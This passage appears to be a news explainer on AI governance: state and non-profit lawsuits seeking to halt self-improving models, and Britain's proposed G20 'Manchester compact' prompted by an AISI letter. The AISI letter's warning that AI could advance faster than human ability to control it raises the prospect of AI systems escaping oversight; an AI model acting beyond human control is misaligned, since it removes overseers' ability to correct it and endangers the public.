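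A judge who accepted all this would still have to define "more capable", which is hard, as the weaknesses of perplexity show. The order would also leave other developers free to continue, including every company in China. A narrower order, such as one requiring outside supervision, would be easier to write and enforce. Florida has already asked for a similar order in its own case against OpenAI, and eight other states want a court to stop the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values (Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*). Florida's request was still pending in mid-November, and no ruling has been reported in the non-profits' case.

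### Britain and the G20

Britain wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester compact" on AI. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced the plan to a parliamentary committee on 30 November, citing a letter from AISI. AISI believes, though it says it is highly uncertain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. It also warned in the letter that no reliable evidence shows today's safety methods will be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

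Burnham wants people to be able to intervene in AI systems, developers to disclose risks and incidents, independent experts to check them, and the public to benefit. AISI is due to propose technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Britain can offer expertise, and AISI's budget is about eight times the roughly $10 million a year that its American counterpart gets (Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026)).

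Expertise won't be enough without the United States and China. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, enikos.gr's Greek summary of reporting by Politico, suggests that Burnham will probably avoid any big move in Miami, where he takes over the G20 presidency from Trump, and start private talks instead. Few people know what form the compact would take. The summit where leaders are supposed to agree on it begins on 27 November 2027, and Burnham has acknowledged that the world can't wait until then to act.
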